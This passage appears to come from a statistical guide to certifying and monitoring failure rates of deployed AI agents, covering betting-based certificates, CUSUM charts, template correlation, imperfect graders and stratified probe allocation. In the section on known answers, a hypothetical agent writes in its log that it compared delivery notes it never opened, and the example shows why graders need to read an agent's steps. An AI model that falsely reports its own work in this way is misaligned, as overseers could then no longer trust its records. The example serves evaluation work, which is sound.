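A certificate is anytime-valid if its error limit holds however often the operator checks the results and whenever they stop. One way to construct one is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim the operator wants to refute, such as "the failure rate is L or higher", where L might be 1 in 1,000.

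1. The gambler starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before each probe, the gambler chooses a bet λ between 0 and 1.
3. If the system passes, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λL. If it fails, the stake is multiplied by 1 − λ(1 − L).
4. The operator issues the certificate when the stake reaches 20.

If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Because this limit covers the whole run of probes, the operator can check the stake after every one. Repeating the calculation for every possible L gives an upper bound on the failure rate after each probe. These bounds form a confidence sequence, and there is a 95% chance that all of them hold at once.

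The number of probes needed depends on the size of the bet, λ. With λ = 1, the stake reaches 20 after about 3,000 probes without a failure, almost the same number as under the rule of three, but a single failure loses 99.9% of the stake and takes about 6,900 more probes to make up. With λ = 0.8, certification takes about 3,750 probes with no failures, 5,750 with one and 7,760 with two, which is 21% to 25% more than fixed plans that allow the same numbers of failures.

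In return, the operator can continue after a failure without choosing a new plan. With λ = 0.8, a system that fails on 1 probe in 10,000 will eventually be certified, after about 4,700 probes on average. A system whose failure rate is half the limit may never be certified with λ = 0.8, but with λ = 0.5 it needs about 19,500 probes on average. Since nobody knows the right λ beforehand, practical methods divide the stake among many values of λ.

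A gambler can also bet that the failure rate has risen. The stake then grows with each failure, and a large stake raises the alarm. This works poorly when the rise comes late. A gambler who bets on a doubling for a year while the rate stays at 1 in 1,000 loses nearly everything, and after a real doubling would need about 95,000 probes just to win it back. Dividing the stake among several gamblers who start at different times solves this. With twelve gamblers, one starting each month, the alarm comes about 15,000 probes after a doubling, or a few thousand more if the rise falls between two starting dates. The chance of any false alarm during the year is at most 5%.

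### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories have long watched for rises with the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. A version that watches for a doubling from 1 in 1,000 works like this:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 1 for each failed probe.
3. Subtract 1/693 for each passed probe, but never let the score fall below zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, such as 5.75.

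At the old rate, failures come every 1,000 probes on average, so the score tends to fall back to zero between them. When the rate doubles, they come every 500 probes on average and the score climbs. The score can't go below zero, so a long period with few failures doesn't offset a later rise in the failure rate.

With 10,000 probes a month and a rise that can begin at any time, the methods compare as follows:

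| Method | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average probes to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly count, alarm at 16 failures | 45% | 11,700 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5.75 | 44% | 8,400 |
| Monthly count, alarm at 20 failures | 4% | 20,600 |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.2 | 5% | 14,500 |
| Anytime-valid alarm, twelve starts | at most 5% | 15,000 or somewhat more |

CUSUM does better than the monthly counts here because it can signal a rise before the month ends. But its threshold depends on the old rate and on how long the chart will run. Dubey and Huo compared detection methods on simulated data from a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers, where a miss is a set that omits the right answer. The permitted miss rate was 10%. They gave CUSUM and a related chart the exact miss rate after the change, which an operator would not normally know. When misses rose to 12.3%,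 these charts detected the rise within 5,000 questions in about 92% of runs, compared with 60% for the anytime-valid alarm. For rises to 14.6% or more, every method detected the rise in at least 97.8% of runs.

The charts' thresholds had been set to give a 5% chance of a false alarm over 5,000 questions. When the charts ran for 20,000 questions with the same thresholds, false alarms occurred in 19% to 27% of runs, compared with 3.6% for the anytime-valid alarm. CUSUM seems the better choice for an operator who has a stable baseline and can tolerate an occasional false alarm. The anytime-valid alarm is better suited to a deployment with no planned end, or to an operator who has to justify the false-alarm rate to someone else.

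### What a model update does to old probes

A new model needs a new record. Dubey and Huo replaced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters with one with 0.5 billion and aimed to keep the miss rate at 10%. The miss rate was 8.9% when they recalibrated the service on fresh questions and 15.4% when they kept the old model's calibration.

Tal and colleagues start the count from zero for each new version because they regard it as a different product. This can be too lenient when the new version is a repair made after a failure. Littlewood and Wright studied this situation in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997). They found it more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian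 Inference Problems* (2025).

After a failure, an operator can either keep the old record and add probes to it or start a new one. In the simple binomial calculation, which rule is stricter depends on when the failure happened. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a record with one failure needs 4,742 probes in total, whereas a new record with no failures needs 2,995. If the system fails on probe 100, keeping the old record requires 4,642 more probes, compared with 2,995 for starting again. If it fails on probe 2,900, keeping the record requires only 1,842 more. The two rules require the same number of additional probes if the failure happens on probe 1,747. A cautious operator can calculate both numbers and run the larger one.

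Other methods use more of the evidence from before a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys Bayesian methods that use safe driving from before a software change to argue for safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* describes models in which the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults. In one of its examples, a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours, or once every 187 hours on average, but the fitted model estimates that by the end of the test the rate had fallen to one failure every 333 hours.

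These methods require a reason to believe that the new version is no worse. There is rarely a good one for a new language model, since a model that is better overall can still be worse at spotting duplicate invoices. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that data from earlier versions probably can't feasibly support a reliability claim for machine-learning software, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work. The old probes can still serve as a baseline for a two-period comparison and help the operator guess how many failures to allow in the next plan.

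Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate an operator can certify. If the operator changes the agent's instructions every week and treats each change as a new version, each version gets only about 2,300 probes. Even if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1.3 in 1,000, more than four times the bound after a month without failures.

### Short and long counting windows

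Even between updates, the failure rate can drift as suppliers change their invoice formats or a connected tool starts to malfunction. An operator who counts failures over a recent window of probes has to choose how long the window is. Suppose the old rate is 1 in 1,000, and each window length has its own alarm threshold, set so that the chance of a false alarm is just under 5% each time the operator checks.

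| Window | Alarm at | Power if the rate doubled | Power if the rate rose by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a month, 2,500 probes | 6 failures | 38% | 10% |
| One month, 10,000 probes | 16 failures | 84% | 19% |
| One year, 120,000 probes | 139 failures | nearly 100% | 83% |

These figures assume that the higher rate lasted for the whole window. If the rate doubled only a month ago, the one-year window still includes eleven months at the old rate, and its power is 23%. The short window misses most doublings but is almost certain to catch a tenfold rise within about a week.

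A short window is therefore better for catching sudden breakdowns, and a long one is better for catching slow decline. An operator can run both by splitting the false-alarm allowance between them. CUSUM partly avoids the choice because its score depends only on the probes since it was last at zero. But the chart must still be designed for a particular size of rise, and one designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate is slow to detect a 25% increase.

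### Failure types that nobody has seen yet

All of these methods count failures without distinguishing between kinds. A developer may be more worried about a new kind of failure than about another instance of one they already know how to handle. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an anytime-valid bound on the chance that the next task produces a type of failure not seen before.

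Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they observe will belong to a species not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance, published in 1953, is the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once. If 50 of 5,000 observed animals were the only ones of their species in the sample, the chance is about 1%. Ordinary error margins for this estimate hold only if the sample size is chosen in advance, but a developer wants to keep testing until the estimate is low enough.

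Li and colleagues solve this with bets of the kind described above. Their gambler bets that the chance of a new failure type has fallen below some value. Many new types appear early in testing and would ruin a gambler who started at once, so Li and colleagues spread the stake over different starting times. The method works because, if the system and its tasks stay the same, the chance of a new type cannot rise as testers see more types. An upper bound from earlier tasks therefore still holds for later ones.

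They tested the bound on 4,961 real sessions between people and AI coding agents. An AI model identified the failures, and a clustering procedure grouped them into 538 types. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew sessions at random from this collection, so they could calculate the true chance of a new failure type at every step. That chance started at around 15% and slowly fell below 10%. The bound, set at 95% confidence, stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials. Stopping once the bound fell below 10% would have taken 3,045 sessions on average.

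That count assumes someone correctly labels every session. Li and colleagues instead used a cheaper AI labeller and checked a random tenth of its labels. They needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

This bound can't replace a ceiling on the probe failure rate p. A bad agent that fails on 15% of tasks, always in the same familiar way, has no chance of producing a new failure type. A ceiling on the overall failure rate also covers new types if it was measured on the same kind of tasks. Seeded probes usually don't meet that condition, because an operator writes them to test for failures somebody has already thought of. To apply the method of Li and colleagues, the operator has to sample tasks from real use, or from a source whose difference from real use is known exactly, and then have someone look for failures without an answer key.

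## Repeated probes and imperfect grading

So far, we have treated 10,000 probes as 10,000 independent trials, each graded without error. An operator learns less if the probes come from a few templates or the grader makes mistakes, sometimes only as much as 100 independent, correctly graded probes would show.

### The design effect

Suppose the finance department writes 100 templates for duplicate invoices and uses each one 100 times, with a different supplier, date and amount. Probes from the same template tend to pass or fail together. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how strongly they do so. It is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between templates:

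ρ = variance between templates / (variance between templates + variance within templates)

If ρ is 0, sharing a template makes no difference. If ρ is 1, the probes from a given template either all fail or all pass. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second probe from a template fails, given that the first one did.

The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent trials. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For groups of equal size m,

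design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of probes. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 10,000 probes are equivalent to about 917 independent ones. If the probes show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is 0.33%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 were independent. If each template always fails or never does, the effective number of probes is 100, one per template, and the bound is 3%.

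| How the operator makes 10,000 probes | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 100 uses each | 5,025 | 917 | 198 | 100 |
| 1,000 templates, 10 uses each | 9,174 | 5,263 | 1,818 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 templates, one use each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Reusing the same templates soon adds little. With ρ = 0.1, 100 templates can never be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent probes, and using each template 100 times is already equivalent to 917.

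*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes putting the effective number into a binomial formula as only a first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 100 templates and ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of 0.13%. But if a few templates share a weakness that makes the agent fail about a tenth of the time, and the agent never fails on the others, the bound is 0.30%, the highest that any pattern with ρ = 0.1 can produce. The simple formula's 0.33% is therefore slightly cautious, while the beta-binomial figure depends on an assumption about the templates that can't be tested without observed failures.

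### Choosing a value for ρ

A clean record also contains no information about ρ. Every probe has the same result, so both variances are zero and the formula gives 0/0. The operator has to assume a value or estimate one from failures common enough to measure.

Published values of ρ are mostly well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a test of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, which is close to using a template ten times. The standard error was 1.88 times what the usual formula gave, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

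Repeating the same task can give higher correlations. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 when they ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so 93 tasks had the same result on every attempt.

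Rare failures may have different causes from common ones, so a value of ρ taken from common failures could be badly wrong. An operator who has to convince a sceptic can assume ρ = 1 and count templates rather than individual probes. Once a rare failure occurs, the operator can run more probes from the same template and use the share that fail as a rough estimate of ρ.

The operator should also state whether it is counting prompts or responses. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out, readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from this, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters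 to them.

### Reruns and new probes

Results vary because of what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the model's own randomness. For example, an agent may catch a forged invoice on Monday and miss an identical one on Tuesday. Data noise comes from the choice of probes, some of which are harder than others. Rerunning a probe measures prediction noise but can't reveal data noise, which requires new probes.

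With n different tasks, each run T times, Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average result as

variance = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance within tasks) / (nT)

If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, so is the second term, and the operator can reduce the variance only by using more tasks. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower it by another 47%.

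Turning down the model's randomness doesn't help either. Miller gives an example in which setting it to zero makes the model always pass or always fail a given question, which triples the variance between questions. Changing the setting would also mean testing a different system from the one in use.

Reruns are still useful for diagnosis. If the agent misses a forged invoice, 50 more attempts can show whether it always misses that invoice or only occasionally. Reusing probes also helps when an operator compares two versions of a system, because differences in probe difficulty largely cancel out. For a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 11 percentage points if they answer different questions and 8 if they answer the same ones. Averaging over reruns as well reduces this difference to between 2 and 4 points. However,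 a system may learn to recognise probes it has seen before.

### What a known answer settles

When a probe task has a known answer, a program can detect any failure that shows in the outcome. For example, it can compare the €4,130 an agent booked with the invoice's correct total of €4,310, or check whether the agent paid a planted duplicate. Apart from mistakes in the answer key, such grading is nearly free of error.

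A concealed shortcut is harder to catch. Suppose the agent holds the duplicate but writes in its log that it compared two delivery notes it never opened. The outcome matches the known answer, so the agent passes the probe. Someone has to read and judge the agent's steps to find the failure.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case involving an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A customer asks what is in the cart, remembers a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A check of the final order would show only whether the agent had placed it. It is a matter of judgment whether the agent should first have pointed out the milk in the cart.

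It makes sense to count the two kinds of failure separately, since errors in grading mostly affect the second.

### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader catches a share s of failures, the rate of failures it reports is sp. A clean record bounds sp at 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(ns)

With 10,000 probes, a grader that catches 80% of failures raises the bound from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000, and one that catches 20% raises it to 15 in 10,000. If the grader tends to miss every failure from certain templates, this increase multiplies the one from the design effect. For a grader that catches 80% of failures, the 917 effective probes become 734 and the bound rises to about 41 in 10,000, nearly 14 times the original 3 in 10,000.

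Zhang and colleagues show how small s can be. In 100 test conversations, the ordering agent's automatic quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. An AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the gate did not receive those notes. When such a gate flags nothing, the result does not bound the failure rate, because s may be zero.

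An operator can measure s by giving the grader outputs that contain known failures. If the grader catches 30 out of 30, s is at least 88% at 97.5% confidence. Combining this with a 97.5% bound from the clean record gives a ceiling on the failure rate of 4.2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence overall. The planted failures have to resemble the agent's real failures, which is the transport assumption applied to the grader.

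### False alarms

For rare failures, false alarms distort the count more than misses do. Let f be the chance that the grader flags a correct result. The expected share of flagged probes is

sp + f(1 − p)

If f is 0.1%, the grader produces about 10 false alarms in 10,000 probes. An agent that fails on 1 probe in 10,000 adds about one real failure. An operator who counted all 11 flags as failures would calculate an upper bound of 18 in 10,000, 18 times the true rate.

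Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.9, 11 flags give an estimate of 1.1 in 10,000, which is close to the truth. But chance typically moves the number of flags by about 3 in either direction. With 14 flags the estimate is 4.4 in 10,000, and with 8 it is −2.2 in 10,000, which is impossible.

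The operator also needs to know f precisely. If f is 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the difference is as large as the failure rate. Estimating f to within 0.01 percentage points requires the grader to label about 380,000 correct results.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With those figures, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were below zero, because one of the judge's error rates for that catalogue was estimated from only three labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that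 the correction also becomes unstable when s is close to f, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

A new model may require new measurements of s and f. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the behaviour it reads, so an operator can't generally reuse rates measured on one agent for another. When the calibration data don't cover the new agent, the paper recommends reporting a range of possible rates instead of one corrected figure.

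### A second review of every flag

At these rates it is much easier to have a person check every flagged probe, since eleven flags a month take little time to check. The operator then no longer needs to know f. If the person confirms one of the flags and s is 0.9, the upper bound is 4.74/(0.9 × 10,000), or 5.3 in 10,000.

The second reviewer should be independent of the first. Asking the same AI judge again mostly repeats its mistakes, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to such repeated judgments. If their correlation is 0.5, ten verdicts from one judge are worth fewer than two independent ones. Human reviewers can also be swayed by the AI judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls the labels towards it. An operator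 can reduce this bias by hiding the verdict and mixing in some probes that passed.

Reviewing flags can remove many mistaken ones. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues describe, a second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 suspected issues and confirmed only 85. But review can't recover failures that the first grader never flagged, and careful people miss some too. When two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations with the ordering agent, they disagreed on eight, seven of which contained a real defect that one of them had missed.

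### Judges whose error rates lie within limits

Some failures need judgment and are common enough that people can't review every flag. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a way to estimate the failure rate when the operator knows only a range for s and a range for f. It has four steps:

1. People label a small random sample of outputs, and an AI judge labels the same sample.
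2. The two sets of labels give a range for s and a range for f. The default is a 75% Bayesian interval for each.
3. The judge alone labels a much larger set.
4. A program searches for the values of p, s and f that make all the labels most probable, keeping s and f within their ranges.

The ranges keep the program from settling on implausible error rates when there are few human labels, but they can bias the estimate. If a range excludes the true value, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

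They tested the method on simulated data and three public datasets. On two collections of online comments, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments or hate speech. On the third dataset, SafeRLHF, they estimated how often another model gave unsafe answers. The method's mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimated and true rates, was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods that also treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the strongest competitor's. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

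Rare failure rates remain difficult to estimate. In one simulation, the true failure rate was 1%, and the judge caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 1% of correct outputs. With 10,000 judge labels, the average estimate was 2.0% with 25 human labels and 1.8% with 100. Individual estimates were sometimes far off, and even with 100 human labels the root-mean-square error was nearly 8 percentage points. At this failure rate, a sample of 100 outputs contains no failures 37% of the time, and such a sample can't be used to estimate s. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, an error in f matters far more than an equal error in s. At a failure rate of 1%, it matters 99 times as much.

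A related method, from *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the failure rate is below a limit. It estimates s and f from a small human-labelled set and makes the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in both. In the paper's simulations, with a limit of 25% and 100 human labels, every practical method did worse than an ideal one that knew s and f exactly. Feng and colleagues caution that their normal approximations may lose precision for rare failures. If f is 0.1%, for instance, a set of 100 human labels will usually contain no false alarms, and the formula then treats f as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. They suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a remedy, but with 100 correct outputs and no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on f is still 3%, far too high to certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

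## Dividing probes among task types

A deployment usually handles several kinds of task, and a low overall failure rate can hide a serious problem in a rare kind. Suppose an office agent's traffic is 90% email, 9% code changes and 1% payments, and the operator has 3,000 probes to run. If the operator divides the probes in proportion to traffic, only 30 of them test payments.

Each task type is a stratum, with its own probes and its own failure rate. For type i, let wᵢ be its share of the traffic, pᵢ its failure rate and nᵢ its number of probes. The overall rate is

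p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

If the agent fails on 1 email in 10,000, 1 code change in 1,000 and 1 payment in 100, the overall failure rate, weighted by each task type's share of traffic, is 2.8 in 10,000, and payments account for more than a third of all failures. The operator has to use this weighted rate rather than the share of all probes that failed, unless the probes are divided among task types in the same proportions as the traffic.

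### The ceiling after a clean record

For small failure rates, the chance that every probe passes is close to

e^−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …)

The sum in the exponent is the expected number of failed probes. When it exceeds 3, the chance of a clean record drops below 5%, so a clean record rules out every combination of rates that would produce more than three failed probes on average. The ceiling on p is the highest overall rate among the remaining combinations.

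To find it, treat the three expected failures as a budget. Raising pᵢ uses up the budget in proportion to nᵢ and raises p in proportion to wᵢ, so each unit of budget adds wᵢ/nᵢ to the overall rate. The worst case spends the whole budget on the type with the largest ratio of traffic share to probes:

U ≈ 3 × the largest wᵢ/nᵢ

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives the general form, which it calls a fixed-count rule. The evaluator fixes all the counts before seeing any results. If the whole record is clean, the evaluator keeps every combination of rates for which the sum of nᵢ × −ln(1 − pᵢ) is at most ln(1/α), where α is the permitted chance of error, and takes the worst one. With α = 5%, ln(1/α) is 2.996. An operator who moves probes between types after seeing some results needs a different calculation.

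Proportional allocation gives each task type the same share of the probes as it has of the traffic, which makes every ratio equal to 1/n. The ceiling is then 3/n, the same as without any division into types. No other allocation can guarantee a lower ceiling, because an agent that fails at a rate of 3/n on every type has a 5% chance of a clean record however the operator divides the probes.

### Email, code and payments

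With 3,000 probes and no failures, the choice of allocation makes a large difference to what the operator can say about payments:

| Allocation | Probes (email / code / payments) | Overall ceiling | Email | Code | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,700 / 270 / 30 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.1% | about 10% |
| Equal | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.27% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 300 for payments, the rest proportional | 2,455 / 245 / 300 | 0.11% | 0.12% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

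At a probe share of 0.01, the 3,000 probes are mixed with 300,000 real tasks, of which 3,000 are payments. A clean record allows up to 300 real failures, as before. Under proportional allocation, the record doesn't rule out that all 300 are payments, which would mean that one payment in ten failed.

Equal allocation solves this but nearly triples the overall ceiling, because email gets only a third of the probes. The allocation in the last row of the table seems the best compromise, because moving 270 probes to payments lowers the ceiling for payments tenfold and raises the overall ceiling by only 10%.

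Extra payment probes also help when the traffic changes. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) recommends testing each class of demand in proportion to how often it occurs, but notes that the actual mix may differ from the one used in testing. Suppose payments grow from 1% to 3% of the traffic and email shrinks by the same amount. Under proportional allocation, the overall ceiling rises from 0.10% to 0.29%, because the same 30 payment probes now cover three times as much of the traffic. With 300 payment probes, it stays at 0.11%. With equal allocation, it can't exceed 0.30% whatever the mix of the three types, which makes equal allocation a reasonable choice for an operator who doesn't know the mix.

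Dividing the traffic more finely takes many more probes if every type needs its own low ceiling. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for each of 25 types takes about 75,000 probes. *FailureScope* (2026), which diagnoses language models' weaknesses by cluster of tasks, compares allocations across 25 clusters. With 25 tests, equal allocation gives each cluster about one, but the paper calls for at least three to estimate a failure rate. From 100 tests upwards, equal allocation did slightly better than proportional because it gave the small clusters more tests.

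### Several claims at once

The table gives four ceilings per row, and the operator may want all four to hold at once. They do, at 95% confidence and without any correction, if the operator reports them only when all 3,000 probes pass. If any ceiling were too low, the true failure rate would be high enough that the chance of all 3,000 probes passing would be below 5%.

The correction is necessary if each type gets its own certificate whenever its own probes pass, regardless of the others. The chance that at least one of the three certificates is wrong can then reach 14%. Dividing the 5% by three raises the constant from ln 20, or 3.0, to ln 60, or 4.1. With 1,000 probes per type, the ceilings rise from 0.30% to 0.41%. With 30 payment probes, the ceiling for payments is about 13%.

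The fixed-count rule gives no bound after a failure, but the Poisson constants from the single-rate rule still work. After one failed probe of any type, the operator can replace 3 with 4.74 in the formula for the overall ceiling, or with 6.30 after two. Under equal allocation, one failure raises the ceiling from 0.27% to 0.43%. This ceiling is valid but slightly higher than necessary, because it ignores which type failed.

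### Allocation by harm

A failed payment usually does more damage than a clumsy email. Reliability researchers have taken such differences into account since at least the early 1990s. *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing* (Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, 1993) extended a reliability model to the cost of errors and compared testing strategies by their upper bounds on cost. *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation* (Gutjahr, 1995) proposed measuring unreliability by the expected cost of failures in real use.

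Let hᵢ be the average harm from one failure of type i. The expected harm per task is the sum of wᵢhᵢpᵢ, and the budget argument gives its ceiling after a clean record:

3 × the largest wᵢhᵢ/nᵢ

To make the ceiling as low as possible, the operator should allocate probes in proportion to each task type's traffic share times the harm per failure. Suppose a failure costs €10 for email, €200 for code and €5,000 for payments. With traffic shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the products are €9, €18 and €50, so the 3,000 probes divide into 351 for email, 701 for code and 1,948 for payments.

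| Allocation | Ceiling on expected loss per million tasks | Ceiling on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to traffic | €4,750,000 | 0.10% |
| 300 for payments, the rest proportional | €500,000 | 0.11% |
| Equal | €150,000 | 0.27% |
| Proportional to traffic share × harm | €77,000 | 0.77% |

The allocation that best limits the loss is the worst of the four at limiting the number of failures, so the operator has to decide which matters more. The harm figures don't have to be exact. If a failed payment turned out to cost €10,000, the same probes would give an upper bound of €154,000 on the loss, compared with €127,000 for the best allocation at that figure.

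### Neyman allocation

The allocations so far minimise a ceiling. A textbook on survey sampling would more likely recommend Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934 and which minimises the variance of the estimated overall rate. That variance is the sum of

wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

over the types, and it is lowest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). A type therefore gets more probes if it is common or if its results vary a lot, and for rare failures the variation grows with the square root of the failure rate.

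With the rates from the start of this section, Neyman allocation gives 2,103 probes to email (failure rate 1 in 10,000), 665 to code (1 in 1,000) and 232 to payments (1 in 100). The variance is 41% lower than under proportional allocation. But calculating this allocation requires the failure rates, which the operator is trying to measure.

The usual remedy, a pilot, works badly when failures are rare. The operator runs some probes of each type, estimates the variances and divides the remaining probes accordingly. Suppose the pilot has 100 probes of each type. In 90% of pilots, neither email nor code produces a failure, so both have an estimated variance of zero and get no further probes. If at least one payment probe has failed, all the remaining 2,700 probes go to payments. Email, with 90% of the traffic, is left with its 100 pilot probes and a ceiling of 3% on its failure rate. If no payment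 probe has failed either, all three estimates are zero and the formula can't divide the remaining probes.

An operator can avoid this by guessing the rates and fixing the allocation before the first probe. A bad guess makes the allocation less efficient but doesn't invalidate the ceiling. If all probes in the 2,103 / 665 / 232 split pass, the overall ceiling is 0.13% and the ceiling for payments is 1.3%, whatever the guess was.

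### Methods from 2026

Several recent papers keep the pilot and propose ways to correct the estimated variances. They address the cost of general AI model evaluation, where errors are common.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, study how to divide repeated runs among a benchmark's questions, so each question is a stratum. They found the same problem when a question has only successes in the pilot. It typically gets just the one further run that the procedure guarantees. They address this with a shared Bayesian prior, which uses the pilot results on all questions to estimate how much success rates vary between questions, and from that the variance of each question. A question with only successes then still has a positive variance estimate.

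They tested this on 107 combinations of a model and a set of questions, using 1,024 recorded answers per question. With budgets of 8 to 64 runs per question, the shared prior reduced the variance of the benchmark score by 12.8% to 33.6% on average, compared with giving every question the same number of runs. Neyman allocation based on the raw pilot results reduced it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though they chose its settings with hindsight. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

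Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, add randomness instead. After a small pilot, their method works one label at a time:

1. For each stratum, draw a plausible variance at random from a distribution that is wide when the stratum has few labels and narrow when it has many.
2. Calculate how much one more label would reduce the total variance if the drawn values were true.
3. Label an item from the stratum with the largest reduction, and repeat.

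The method occasionally draws a high variance for a stratum with few labels, so that stratum keeps getting some labels even if all its results have been the same. In a simulation with five strata, whose error rates ran from 2% to 35%, the method's mean squared error was 0.99 to 1.14 times that of an allocation based on the true variances. The ratio was 1.36 to 1.49 for equal allocation and 4.7 to 79 for a greedy rule that treated the estimated variances as exact.

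The results were similar on real data. Morikawa and colleagues trained a classifier on CivilComments, a public set of online comments, and divided the test comments into fifths by the classifier's confidence. The classifier mislabeled 31.2% of the comments in the least confident fifth and 2.1% in the most confident. With a budget of 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gives 703 to the least confident fifth. Their method gave that fifth 695, and the greedy rule gave it 1,506. The greedy rule's error rose from 1.8 times the ideal allocation's at 100 labels to 34 times at 2,000. That would make sense if the rule never returns to a stratum whose pilot sample happened to contain no errors, since more labels elsewhere can't correct that stratum's estimate.

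A smaller model can also replace the pilot. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a smaller model answer every question ten times. They group the questions by how much the model's answers vary in meaning, and estimate the variance in each group from how often those answers agree. The estimated standard deviations can't exceed 0.5, and they add 0.75 to each one, so a question in a group where the small model's answers always agree still gets at least 60% as much weight as one in the most uncertain group.

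On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling to reach the same precision. On one of them, a test of academic knowledge with 3,000 questions, its average squared error was 83.7% of that of random sampling. The figure was 91.4% for proportional allocation, 90.9% for equal allocation and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true variances, so the gain was modest even when the variances were known.

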